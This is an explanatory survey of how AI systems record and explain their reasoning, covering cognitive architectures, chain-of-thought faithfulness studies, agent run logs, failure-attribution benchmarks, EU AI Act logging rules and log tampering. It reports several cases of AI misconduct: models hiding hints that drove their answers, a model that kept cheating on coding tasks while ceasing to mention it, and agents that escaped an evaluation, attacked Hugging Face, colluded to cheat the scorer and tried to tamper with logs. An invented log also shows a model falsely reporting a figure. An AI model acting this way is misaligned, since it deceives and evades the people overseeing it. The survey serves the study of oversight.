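*Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive (C4) Modeling* (Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti, 2025) describes how the agents use information about their own reasoning. Every module's output is available in human-readable form, and a separate module explains the agent's decisions in English. The agent also keeps memories of how it has interpreted things, reasoned and acted, which are close to McCarthy's journal.

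The agents also estimate how much confidence a decision deserves. If a fact the decision depends on would take too much computation to work out, the agent can decide without it and lower its confidence. Vague or incomplete sensory input also affects confidence. The agent then uses this estimate to judge whether it understands enough to act. If this process were recorded, a person could see which information the agent had chosen to do without. Most of the earlier systems did not record this kind of control decision.

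The paper is a short survey of the group's systems and does not measure how well these methods work. It also gives no example of an agent that, like Meta-AQUA, finds and corrects a fault in its remembered reasoning.

*Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) includes a longer trace. A ship's mechanic tells the agent that an engine is overheating. The agent searches its ontology for causes and finds two, a blocked pipe and a broken thermostat. It gives each a value of 0.5 because it has no evidence to favour either. It then finds in the maintenance logs that the thermostat is too old, and the mechanic asks for a new one.

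A reader of this trace can see that no step rules out the blocked pipe, so the engine may still overheat after the repair. A reader given only a summary such as "the thermostat was old, so we replaced it" could not see this.

Oruganti and colleagues then used the agent's trace as a standard for judging language models. Six models took over the reasoning layer in turn, for 60 trials in all. In half the trials, the models could also look up English versions of the agent's stored procedures.

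| Behaviour | OntoAgent | Models alone | Models with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking the part's features and location | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Proposed causes before reading the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Chose the suitable search command | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

OntoAgent's own behaviour defined what counted as correct, so its perfect scores don't count as a result. Models lost marks for reading the log before proposing a cause, although a good mechanic might do the same. The trials covered a single task, for which OntoAgent already had suitable procedures, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. One task cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the failures come from how language models work and not from missing knowledge.

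Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the diagnosis procedure in every trial where it was available and followed it in none. A log entry showing that a model retrieved a document is therefore weak evidence that the document influenced what the model did.

On their project page, Oruganti and colleagues rate the models' "determinism and traceability" as "None", because their output can vary even at the setting meant to prevent this. That rating combines two separate properties, since a system that behaves differently on each run can still keep a full record of each run, though repeating a run may not reproduce the behaviour.

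### Can anyone explain a learned model?

*Explaining Explaining* also argues against much of the research on explainable AI, which often supplies reasons for a black box's outputs after the fact. Nirenburg and colleagues quote a 2021 *Science* article in which Babic and colleagues warn that such reasons are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions".

One common type of explanation shows why. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe a method that explains a model *f* by finding a simpler model *g* that behaves similarly for inputs close to the one in question. The method chooses the *g* that minimises

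`mismatch(f, g) + λ × complexity(g)`

where λ sets how strongly to favour simplicity. The mismatch depends only on the two models' outputs. If two black boxes gave the same outputs for all these inputs, the method would have no basis for explaining them differently, even if they had computed the outputs in completely different ways. The explanation can still predict what the model will do with a similar input, which is useful, but it does not identify the steps the model took.

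The group now faces this problem in its own work. Its agents have an ontology of about 9,000 concepts and a lexicon of about 30,000 word senses, the same round figures McShane gave in 2017. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude 4.5, propose new entries to expand both faster. For "Insert the fuse into the holder", it proposed that a holder is a container used for holding. The paper sets out the steps leading to this entry, but it calls them a "post-hoc explanation" and does not claim that they match the model's computation.

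The group relies on checking the entry itself, which people can judge without knowing how the model arrived at it. A program confirms that the concept "container" exists, that containers can have a property for what they are used to do, and that "hold" is a valid value for it. These checks test only whether the entry is consistent with the ontology, so it may pass them and still be wrong. People can also read the entry and correct it.

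*Explaining Explaining* goes further and says that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable". Its main evidence is that explainable-AI research has produced unsatisfying results. Those results are a reason for doubt, but they do not show that every future method will fail.

Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish explanations of individual outputs from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. A prominent example of mechanistic interpretability is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic trained a more readable network to imitate computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. This network used "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable idea. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features had influenced which others.

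When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This change is good evidence that the Texas step was part of the computation. An explanation based only on outputs could not provide such evidence.

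The same study supports the warning about explanations added afterwards. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

"Unexplainable" is therefore too strong, but the successes are limited. Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs describe the imitation, which may work differently from the original model, and they do not explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. Later in 2025, Atakishiyev and colleagues still described the field as in its early stages. Danny's robots displayed each decision as they made it, whereas Anthropic reported that understanding one of these graphs took a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of only tens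 of words.

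## Language-model agents: run logs and the legal duty to keep them

Anthropic's researchers needed full access to a model's inner workings to draw their graphs. Most organisations that run language-model agents have only a run log, in which the software around the model records each event as it happens. From December 2027, EU law will require many AI systems to produce such logs automatically.

### A log with a failed tool call

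A run log usually contains the prompts the model received and its replies. It also contains tool calls (requests to other software, such as a web search), their results, any retries, and messages to other agents, sometimes sent through a shared blackboard. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, also lists timestamps, model versions and errors among the usual contents.

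Suppose someone asks an agent how many fishing licences a county sold in 2025. In this invented log, the first tool call fails:

| Entry | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | "How many fishing licences did the county sell in 2025?" |
| 2 | Model | "I'll look this up in the licence database." |
| 3 | Tool call | `licences(year=2025)`, sent at 10:02:05 |
| 4 | Result | Timeout after 30 seconds |
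| 5 | Model | "The server may be busy. I'll try again." |
| 6 | Tool call | `licences(year=2025)`, sent at 10:02:41 |
| 7 | Result | Timeout after 30 seconds |
| 8 | Model | "The 2025 table can't exist yet. I'll use 2024." |
| 9 | Tool call | `licences(year=2024)`, sent at 10:03:20 |
| 10 | Result | 4,120 |
| 11 | Model | "The county sold 4,120 licences in 2025." |

A reader can find the false statement by comparing entries 9 and 11. The calls and results are as reliable as the software that logged them, and they would show the mistake even if the model had written nothing in between.

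Entry 8 is a different kind of evidence from MYCIN's history tree. The tree listed Rule 037 because the program had applied it, but the model generated entry 8 as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own reasoning, so the sentence about the missing table may have caused the switch to 2024. But each token also depends directly on the request and the two timeouts, so the model might have switched to 2024 even without that sentence, and the reason it gave may be plausible but not the actual cause.

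Logs miss some reasoning because many commercial models do not expose the text they generate while "thinking". Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that the real cause of a failure may lie in those hidden steps.

### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention what changed their answers when they write out their reasoning. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the remaining cases, a log of the reasoning would contain an argument for the new answer but no mention of the hint that led to it.

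How often a model discloses that it used a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but reported fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. A developer who had tested only harmful hints would have concluded that the model disclosed nearly all of its reasoning. *Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models without reasoning training, but that experiment used only hints that relied on the model's tendency to agree with the user.

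These experiments can detect when a model omits an influence that the researchers already know about, but they cannot show that the rest of the text is accurate. A model that mentions a hint may still misdescribe how it used the hint.

Changing the reasoning text is a more direct test. Researchers have cut it short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it to see whether the answer changes. A developer could test the licence log the same way by deleting the sentence about the missing table and running the agent from there. If the agent still requested the 2024 figure on most runs, the switch didn't depend on that sentence.

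Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the influence there. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and that probes applied afterwards did better. This doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect.

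Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to find where a model's written reasoning differs from its computation. For each token, their method translates the activity in successive model layers into words. A classifier then learns which patterns accompany unfaithful reasoning. Someone who rents a commercial model over the internet usually cannot use either method.

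Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by training on it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it.

### Which step caused the failure?

A log with unfaithful reasoning can still help a developer find a mistake, because it also records the calls and their results. The first benchmarks for finding mistakes in agent logs appeared in 2025.

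Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. A method has to name the responsible agent and the "decisive" step. Let `Z(τ)` be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. If agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*, let `τ(i,t)` be the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The decisive error is the earliest mistake for which

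`Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0`

This can be hard to apply. Suppose the agent could have opened the county's annual report and found the 2025 figure there. Doing so at entry 6, instead of repeating the failed call, would have made the run succeed, so entry 6 is decisive if the repeat was a mistake. It was a mistake under the annotation rules in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), which apply to every repetition of a query that has already failed in the same way. Someone who considers one retry after a timeout sensible would choose entry 8.

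Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling Who&When, or roughly 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels and settled these by discussion. Because their consensus is the answer key, the benchmark cannot measure how often people are right.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. Its 148 logs contain 841 errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026), and its strictest measure credits a reported error only if both the location and the type are correct. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces TELBench, which tests how well systems find errors in the logs of agents that research a question on the web.

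The table compares the best scores from the original 2025 papers with results from 2026.

| Benchmark | What a method must find | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Responsible agent | 53.5% | 72.3% |
| Who&When | Exact step | 14.2% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Exact step | – | 80.3% |
| TRAIL | Location and type of each error | 11% | 20.7% |
| TELBench | First error | – | 17.5% |

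The 2026 figures for Who&When and its successor come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its method first links the entries of a log, using explicit rules to match each tool call with its result and a language model to judge where a later step used information from an earlier one. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and tries to identify which correction would have made the run succeed.

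In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared on two top-ten lists. A browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent skipped *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, and counted the film below it instead. The answer given at step 19 was five, but the correct answer was six. DeFA connected the three steps and identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators had.

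The gain is smaller for someone willing to read the surrounding entries. When Deng and colleagues gave the same model, GLM-5.2, the whole log in a single prompt, it found the exact step 17.9 percent of the time but came within three steps 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for DeFA. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single prompt did slightly better than DeFA on this looser measure.

Results also vary with the kind of system that produced the log. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0 percent exact-step accuracy on runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1 percent on runs by a hand-built team.

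#### Planted errors and runs that simply stop

The high score on Who&When Pro comes from an easier test. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. This identifies the faulty step more reliably than human judgement does. But the runs average only 7.5 steps, and in Deng and colleagues' tests a single prompt found the exact step about 70 percent of the time. A natural failure may contain several interacting mistakes, or no single decisive one.

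Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked how often a failed run has a decisive step. They used simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent changes records in a database. For every failed run, they replayed the database changes to find the earliest one after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 percent) had such a change. In the rest, the agent had stopped while success was still possible, so by convention they labeled the point where it stopped.

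On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right 67 to 96 percent of the time. They recommend reporting how far a method beats such a rule. The methods they tested did no better than the rule on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems still clearly beat it on other data.

Their results also suggest that the text of a log may not reveal a failure. They scored several monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is chance).

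- Distance of the model's internal activity from that of successful runs: 0.787
- Length of the log: 0.640
- Distance of the log's text from that of successful runs: 0.551
- A language model, Mistral-24B, that read the log and judged it: 0.433

The text measure did much better, at 0.805, on runs where GPT-4o played the customer. A text monitor's performance may therefore depend partly on who the agent is talking to. The judge was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

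#### Looking further into long logs

Raj and colleagues studied longer logs, with a median length of 100,000 tokens in TRAIL and 286,000 in their own collection, MegaRCA-Mix. They found that models tend to settle on a plausible cause before seeing most of the evidence. Their remedy, Continual Search, prompts the model over several turns to challenge its diagnosis and look for material it has not read.

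On MegaRCA-Mix, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply asking the model to reconsider raised it to only 0.479. The TRAIL result in the table is for GPT-5.5, which improved from 14.3 to 20.7 percent, while Opus 4.8 reached 15.2 percent. Taking a majority vote over four independent diagnoses did worse on TRAIL than a single diagnosis.

More searching does not help once the model has read the whole log. On part of Who&When, where the median log has only 2,400 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 51.6 to 43.7 percent. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the repeated prompts, which pressure the model to abandon correct answers. A stronger model does not always score higher either. On a broader TRAIL score, Claude Fable 5 reached 0.498 with Continual Search and the cheaper Sonnet 5 reached 0.505.

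### From a log to a structured store

If the licence database was down between 10:00 and 10:15, a developer may want to find every answer that followed a timeout in those minutes, which is tedious if the logs are free text. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends the provenance standard PROV to cover agents' prompts, responses and decisions, and links them to the rest of a scientific workflow. A researcher can then follow an error from one agent's output into another's input. The software captures this information in near real time, partly through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

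In the style of PROV, the second failed call might look like this (the field names are illustrative):

```
Activity      call-2
  Agent         licence-assistant, with model version
  Used          arguments-2  (year = 2025)
  Started       10:02:41
  Ended         10:03:11
  Generated     result-2     (timeout)
  Retry of      call-1
```

A program can now search for timeouts, retries or a particular model version. It can also find the request that led to the call and the answer that followed.

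The link between an answer and its support is difficult to record. De Kleer's reasoner reported the premises of each inference, but the software around a language model can confirm only that entries 1 to 10 were in the prompt when the model wrote entry 11. Recording all ten as the source of the answer is accurate but not very informative. DeFA narrows the list by having a language model infer which earlier entries a step used, but the recorded dependency is then an interpretation and may be wrong.

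Even so, structure makes errors easier to find. *CodeTracer* (2026) converts the logs of programming agents into a tree that a model can navigate. All three models tested identified faulty steps much better with the tree than with the raw logs, reaching F1 scores of 46 to 48 percent.

Some agents also keep a long-term memory as a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. Zep, which Rasmussen and colleagues described in 2025, uses a language model to extract facts from conversations. It stores each fact with a link to the message it came from and the period when it was true. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one as no longer valid but keeps it.

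This resembles Doyle's marking of beliefs as "out", but Doyle's system also withdrew whatever depended on them. If a memory of this kind stored 4,120 as the 2025 figure and later corrected it, a budget that an agent had based on the wrong number would not change. Finding that budget would require a record of which facts the agent had used, which run logs lack.

### A language model for the translation, a solver for the proof

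One way to get real inference steps is to have a separate solver do the deduction instead of the language model. In Logic-LM, an early example by Pan and colleagues (2023), the model translates a problem into a formal language and the solver works out the answer. If the solver rejects the translation as badly formed, the model uses the error message to revise it. The restaurant chatbot by Tudor and colleagues, described earlier, divides the work in a similar way.

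Take the rule "Children under 16 need no licence unless they fish for trout", and suppose that Ben, who is 14, fishes for trout. A model could translate the rule in two ways:

```
Narrow:  Under16(x) and not Trout(x)  ->  not NeedsLicence(x)

Broad:   the narrow rule, plus
         Under16(x) and Trout(x)      ->  NeedsLicence(x)
```

With the broad translation, the solver proves that Ben needs a licence. With the narrow one, it can prove neither that he needs one nor that he does not, because the rule covers only children who do not fish for trout. The solver is correct both times. If it outputs a proof, a small independent program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the solver or the language model for the proof itself.

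The checker cannot determine which translation matches the rule. Both are well formed and consistent, so the solver would return no error message. As with the restaurant chatbot, the proof would not explain why the model produced one translation rather than the other.

A developer can reduce this risk by generating several translations and looking for cases in which they give different answers. Ben is such a case, and the official who wrote the rule could say what should happen to him without reading any logic. This tests a reading by what it entails, as Cyc does, with a person supplying the missing knowledge. The test will not expose an error that all the translations share.

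The model may also supply a wrong fact, such as the wrong age for Ben from a misread date of birth. An auditor therefore needs the original text too, as KANI's analysts did.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest general requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime.

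The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes, which Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or a substantial modification of it
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, the data that produced a match, and who verified the result. The AAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record. Providers have to work this out from the system's purpose and risks.

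Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their own control. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. They must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

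None of this applies yet. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The resulting amendment, which appeared in July 2026 in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, leaves Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but moves the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
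| AI in regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Two draft standards should make the duty more concrete. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. It had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*), and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page still listed it as a final draft in September. In May, the European standards bodies published a companion draft for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which builds on the ISO text and connects it to the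 purposes in Article 12. Under the Act, a provider that follows the finished European standard will be presumed to have met the corresponding requirements (Smith, 2026).

### Does a log of events record the reasoning?

A hiring system could log the time, the model version, an application and the score it gave. This record of events would help a regulator discover that scores had changed after an update, but it would not show why one applicant scored 41. The European draft follows the Act in focusing on events. Its contents list has headings for events connected with hazards, modifications and monitoring, but none for inference steps or the reasons for a decision.

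Article 12 also imposes the same logging duty on very different technologies. The 2026 amendment gives knowledge-based systems and agentic AI separate codes, which certification bodies use to describe their expertise, but no separate logging rules. A program like MYCIN could log its history tree, which would show an auditor the rules it had applied. A language-model agent could log its written reasoning, but the auditor would have to treat that as a hypothesis.

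A separate provision, Article 86, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, but the explanation need not be a trace.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of tool calls are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems do high-risk work together. Many serious failures come from the way they work together, for instance when nobody is sure who should check a result. A log can record that a manager clicked "approve", but not whether the manager understood what the agent had done or had time to check it. No court has had to decide whether this reading of the law is right, because the duty does not apply yet.

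### Tampering and privacy

An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to change its own log. In July 2026, agents running OpenAI models broke out of a security evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood Research investigated the incident with the evaluator METR. Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. Their attempts to trick the scoring program included trying to tamper with logs. Raj and colleagues note that investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and that on repeated passes they found evidence they had missed before.

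The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to a computer that the agent cannot reach. A hash chain can then reveal later changes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

`h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)`

If someone alters entry 8 of the licence log, `h(8)` through `h(11)` no longer match. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. A hash chain also cannot detect that the software failed to log an event or wrote a false entry.

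Keeping detailed logs can conflict with privacy. An agent's prompts may contain medical details, job applications or private messages, and a detailed log preserves them even if they were not necessary for the answer. The amended Act states that EU data-protection law continues to apply to personal data processed under it. That law generally requires organisations to limit the personal data they collect and to delete it when they no longer need it, so a provider cannot use Article 12 to justify keeping every prompt indefinitely.

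Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. A developer can instead encrypt the personal text, store it separately, and put only a hash of the encrypted text in the log. Destroying the key later makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain intact. An auditor could still confirm that the agent made a call at 10:02:41, but could no longer read the personal details in it, even if misreading them caused the agent's error.

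## Keeping a complete record small enough to use

Even where the law allows an organisation to keep every log entry, a complete record may be too large for anyone to use. An estimate for a program like the one in the trout example, which lists readings of each sentence and tests what they entail, shows how quickly the number of entries grows.

### A million records for a thousand sentences

Suppose the program reads 1,000 sentences, or about 50 pages. It considers 20 readings of each sentence and applies 50 tests to each reading. These numbers are invented but modest, since five words with two senses each already give 32 readings. If the program records every test, it writes

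1,000 × 20 × 50 = 1,000,000 records

If the program accepts one of the 20 readings of each sentence, 950,000 of the records (95 percent) concern readings it rejected. With *r* readings per sentence, this share is (r − 1)/r, regardless of the length of the text or the number of tests.

Most of those 950,000 records may describe tests that the rejected readings passed. For example, the reading in which Ann queues in a financial bank passes every test until the trout appears. If the program stops testing a reading at its first failure, and that failure is equally likely at any of the 50 tests, a rejected reading takes 25.5 tests on average and the total falls to 534,500 records. Rejected readings still account for 91 percent of these, but only 19,000 records, under 4 percent of the total, describe a failed test.

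All this assumes that the program judges each sentence on its own, which would not work for the trout text. Three neighbouring sentences with 20 readings each have 8,000 joint readings, and 1,000 sentences contain 998 such groups. At 50 tests per joint reading, the program would write about 400 million records. A program that stores nogoods would skip many of these combinations, just as de Kleer's system never lists all 2^n environments.

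### Storage, running time and where to stop

At 500 bytes per record, a million records take up half a gigabyte and 400 million take up 200 gigabytes. Either amount fits on an ordinary disk. But at ten seconds per record, a person would need about 2,800 hours, or 69 working weeks, to go through even the million.

Recording also slows the program down. If a test takes ten microseconds and writing the record takes five, the run takes 50 percent longer. Examining the record takes further time, which some designers have explicitly limited. Nolte and colleagues describe how PRODIGY used traces of old solutions to learn rules for guiding its search. It kept a new rule only if the estimated saving in search time exceeded the time needed to check whether the rule applied. MIDCA runs a statistical monitor and starts the slow analysis of its trace only when the monitor finds an anomaly. It then inspects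 only the part of the trace from its latest phase.

A record of reasoning can be complete only down to a level that its designer has chosen. Writing a record and looking one up are themselves steps, so a program that recorded literally every step would never finish. Soar leaves searches of its own memory out of that memory because including them would "lead to extremely large episodes". Another architecture, SALS, has five layers, each of which monitors the one below, and nothing monitors the top one.

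### Finding the step that matters

A user can query records in a formal language. With a suitable index, the answer could come back almost immediately, even from a million records. But a query finds only what the user thought to ask about, and only if its label in the record matches the query.

Failures often lack such a label. Nolte and colleagues describe failures as the obvious trigger for self-correction, but among the 36 architectures in their review, they know of only one, Metacat, that stores an event as a failure. The others more often have to infer failures from other entries. Some failures leave no entry at all. To detect these, KS02, a program that defends itself against tampering, learns which events occur in every normal processing cycle and looks for a damaged rule if one of them is missing.

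Architectures also differ in how they search their memories. Soar retrieves the most recent episode that matches a description of a situation, and can then move forwards or backwards in time. This helps to reconstruct what happened next, but it can miss an older, more instructive episode that also matches. BICA, a family of architectures that model a self with several points of view, groups episodes by similarity instead of indexing them by time. It can find a related case from long ago if its similarity measure reflects what the two cases have in common. Language models can search logs that have no such index, but they still miss many errors, as the scores in the previous section show.

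### Is the smallest proof the easiest to understand?

Several of the architectures were supposed to make their reasoning explainable, but Nolte and colleagues report that even experts often find the traces very hard to follow. The chemistry professors in Project Halo made a similar complaint about Cyc's explanations, even though those explanations left out unsuccessful reasoning.

One response is to look for the smallest proof of a conclusion. In *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) studied how hard this is for description logics, which are formal languages for describing categories and the relations between them. Programs that use these languages often explain a conclusion by listing a smallest set of statements from which it follows. Alrabbaa and colleagues note that users may still not see why. A full proof supplies the missing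 steps, but it can be so long that the reader loses the argument even if each step is easy.

From the facts "trout are fish" and "fish live in water", a program can derive "trout live in water". It can then combine this conclusion with "trout are fish" to derive "trout are fish that live in water". The proof contains four statements if it can reuse "trout are fish", but five if it is written as a tree, because a tree needs a separate copy for each use. The difference can be much larger in a longer proof. If each of ten successive conclusions uses the statement before it twice, the tree contains 1,024 copies of the starting statement, whereas a proof with reuse needs only one.

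Proofs with reuse are more compact but harder to find. Deciding whether one exists within a given size is NP-complete, even when the list of possible steps is fairly short, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Trees are easier because the smallest tree always consists of the smallest proofs of its premises, so a program can find those first and combine them. With reuse, a larger proof of one premise may be the better choice, because another part of the argument can share its steps. When Alrabbaa and colleagues tested this on proofs from ELK, a widely used reasoner, the smallest trees took less time to find. *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (2021) builds up proofs in a similar way for measures other than size, such as the length of the longest chain of steps.

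The size of a proof is a doubtful measure of its clarity because size depends on how much a single step may do. A reasoner could go directly from the two facts about trout to the conclusion, which gives a proof of only three statements. That may be the best explanation of an easy inference, but for a difficult one the reader would learn no more from it than from the list of supporting facts.

Alrabbaa and colleagues therefore also scored the individual steps with an existing measure of how hard such inferences are. Proofs that eliminate one term from the knowledge base at a time often scored better than ELK's on several of their measures. These scores only predict how readers will respond, so researchers could test them by planting an invalid step in some of the proofs and measuring how often people accept it and how long they take to decide. A proof that people find pleasant to read might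 still do badly on such a test.

### After the knowledge base changes

An old record can become misleading even if nobody alters it. Suppose the trout program's records use `bank1` for a financial institution's building, and an editor later makes `bank1` stand for the institution itself and gives the building a new symbol. The old records would then appear to place Ann inside a company rather than a building.

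Corrected rules cause a similar problem. Suppose a rule says that financial banks contain no fishing water, and the editor adds an exception for banks with a fish pond in the lobby. Someone who rechecks an old rejection against the new rule may conclude that the program made a mistake, when it correctly applied the rule it had at the time.

The usual remedy is to store the version of the knowledge base with each record and never reuse a symbol for a new meaning. The organisation then has to keep the old versions and a table matching old symbols to new ones. Without the table, a query about buildings will miss everything the program recorded before the change.

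The format of the records may also change. MIDCA's developers moved its traces from linked lists to another data structure. MIDCA took its method of matching failure patterns from Meta-AQUA, whose traces were graphs. Nolte and colleagues could not determine how the method works on MIDCA's simpler traces. Only 40 percent of the architectures they reviewed come with a published schema, formalism or concrete description of what they record. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the field lacks shared standards and benchmarks. Six of them had earlier proposed a common vocabulary as part of CRAM, an architecture for robots.

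### What each remedy loses

Most of the architectures in the review represent their reasoning with symbols, usually as events with their inputs and outputs. Some add the goal, the reasons for a decision, or a level of confidence. They take very different approaches to volume:

| Architecture | What it stores | How it limits the record |
|---|---|---|
| Soar | The contents of working memory in each cycle | Stores only the changes between episodes |
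| Metacat | The main ideas and setbacks in solving a puzzle | Keeps a few dozen events out of hundreds |
| H13 | Goals and the processes that helped to achieve them | Merges similar events into patterns and deletes patterns that fall out of use |
| CRAM (as designed) | Mental events with their participants and causes | Divides large events into smaller ones, so the level of detail can vary |
| BICA | Mental states, including past and imagined ones | Sets no limit |

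Soar's method loses no information, but the program has to reconstruct an episode before using it. The other ways of saving space or reading time all have drawbacks.

**Filtering.** In the estimate above, the program could keep all 50 tests for each accepted reading, but only one failed test for each rejected reading. That leaves 69,000 records out of a million. If the trout turns out to be in a photo, the objection to the queue reading disappears, but the program has no record of whether that reading passed its other tests and has to run them again. Filtering by importance is riskier because it could drop the one-scene assumption, which looks too obvious to record until the photo shows it was false.

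The system can save space by grouping similar failures. Suppose 5,000 of the 19,000 rejections rest on the rule that financial banks contain no fishing water. A single entry with a count of 5,000 could replace them. But one of those rejections may come from a sentence about the bank with the fish pond, and the count would hide it. Keeping a list of sentence numbers beside the count avoids most of this loss and takes little space.

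If the record has levels of detail, a reader could start from "rejected the queue reading" and open the tests only if that step looks wrong. This saves reading time, but it saves storage only if the program never writes the lower levels. In SALS, developers can switch off the tracing of machine code in its programming language, but then they can't inspect that level if the fault is there.

H13 summarises events by replacing particular things with categories, so an event involving a chair becomes one involving a physical object. One pattern can then cover many events, but it no longer shows whether a failure was related to chairs. A language model could write more readable summaries, but they might be wrong, so each sentence should link to the entries it summarises.

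Each of H13's patterns has a durability score, which decays over time and rises when the pattern proves useful. The program can delete patterns whose score falls too low. This favours patterns for common situations, so the program may delete a record of a rare but serious failure before the same situation comes up again.

Instead of storing a million records, an organisation could save what it needs to replay the run: the text, the exact versions of the program and knowledge base, the settings, any random numbers, and every answer from an outside source. A thousand sentences of plain text take up little more than 100 kilobytes, and many runs can share one copy of the knowledge base. Anyone who needs the full trace can run the program again, provided the old software still works and the run depends only on what was saved. Replay is least dependable for an agent that uses a commercial language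 model, because the provider may withdraw the model, and the model's output may differ on a second run.

A conventional program like the one in the estimate could sensibly save everything needed for a replay, the justifications of accepted readings, and a grouped list of failures. Most users would need only the justifications and the list. An investigator could replay the run to regenerate the rest of the record.

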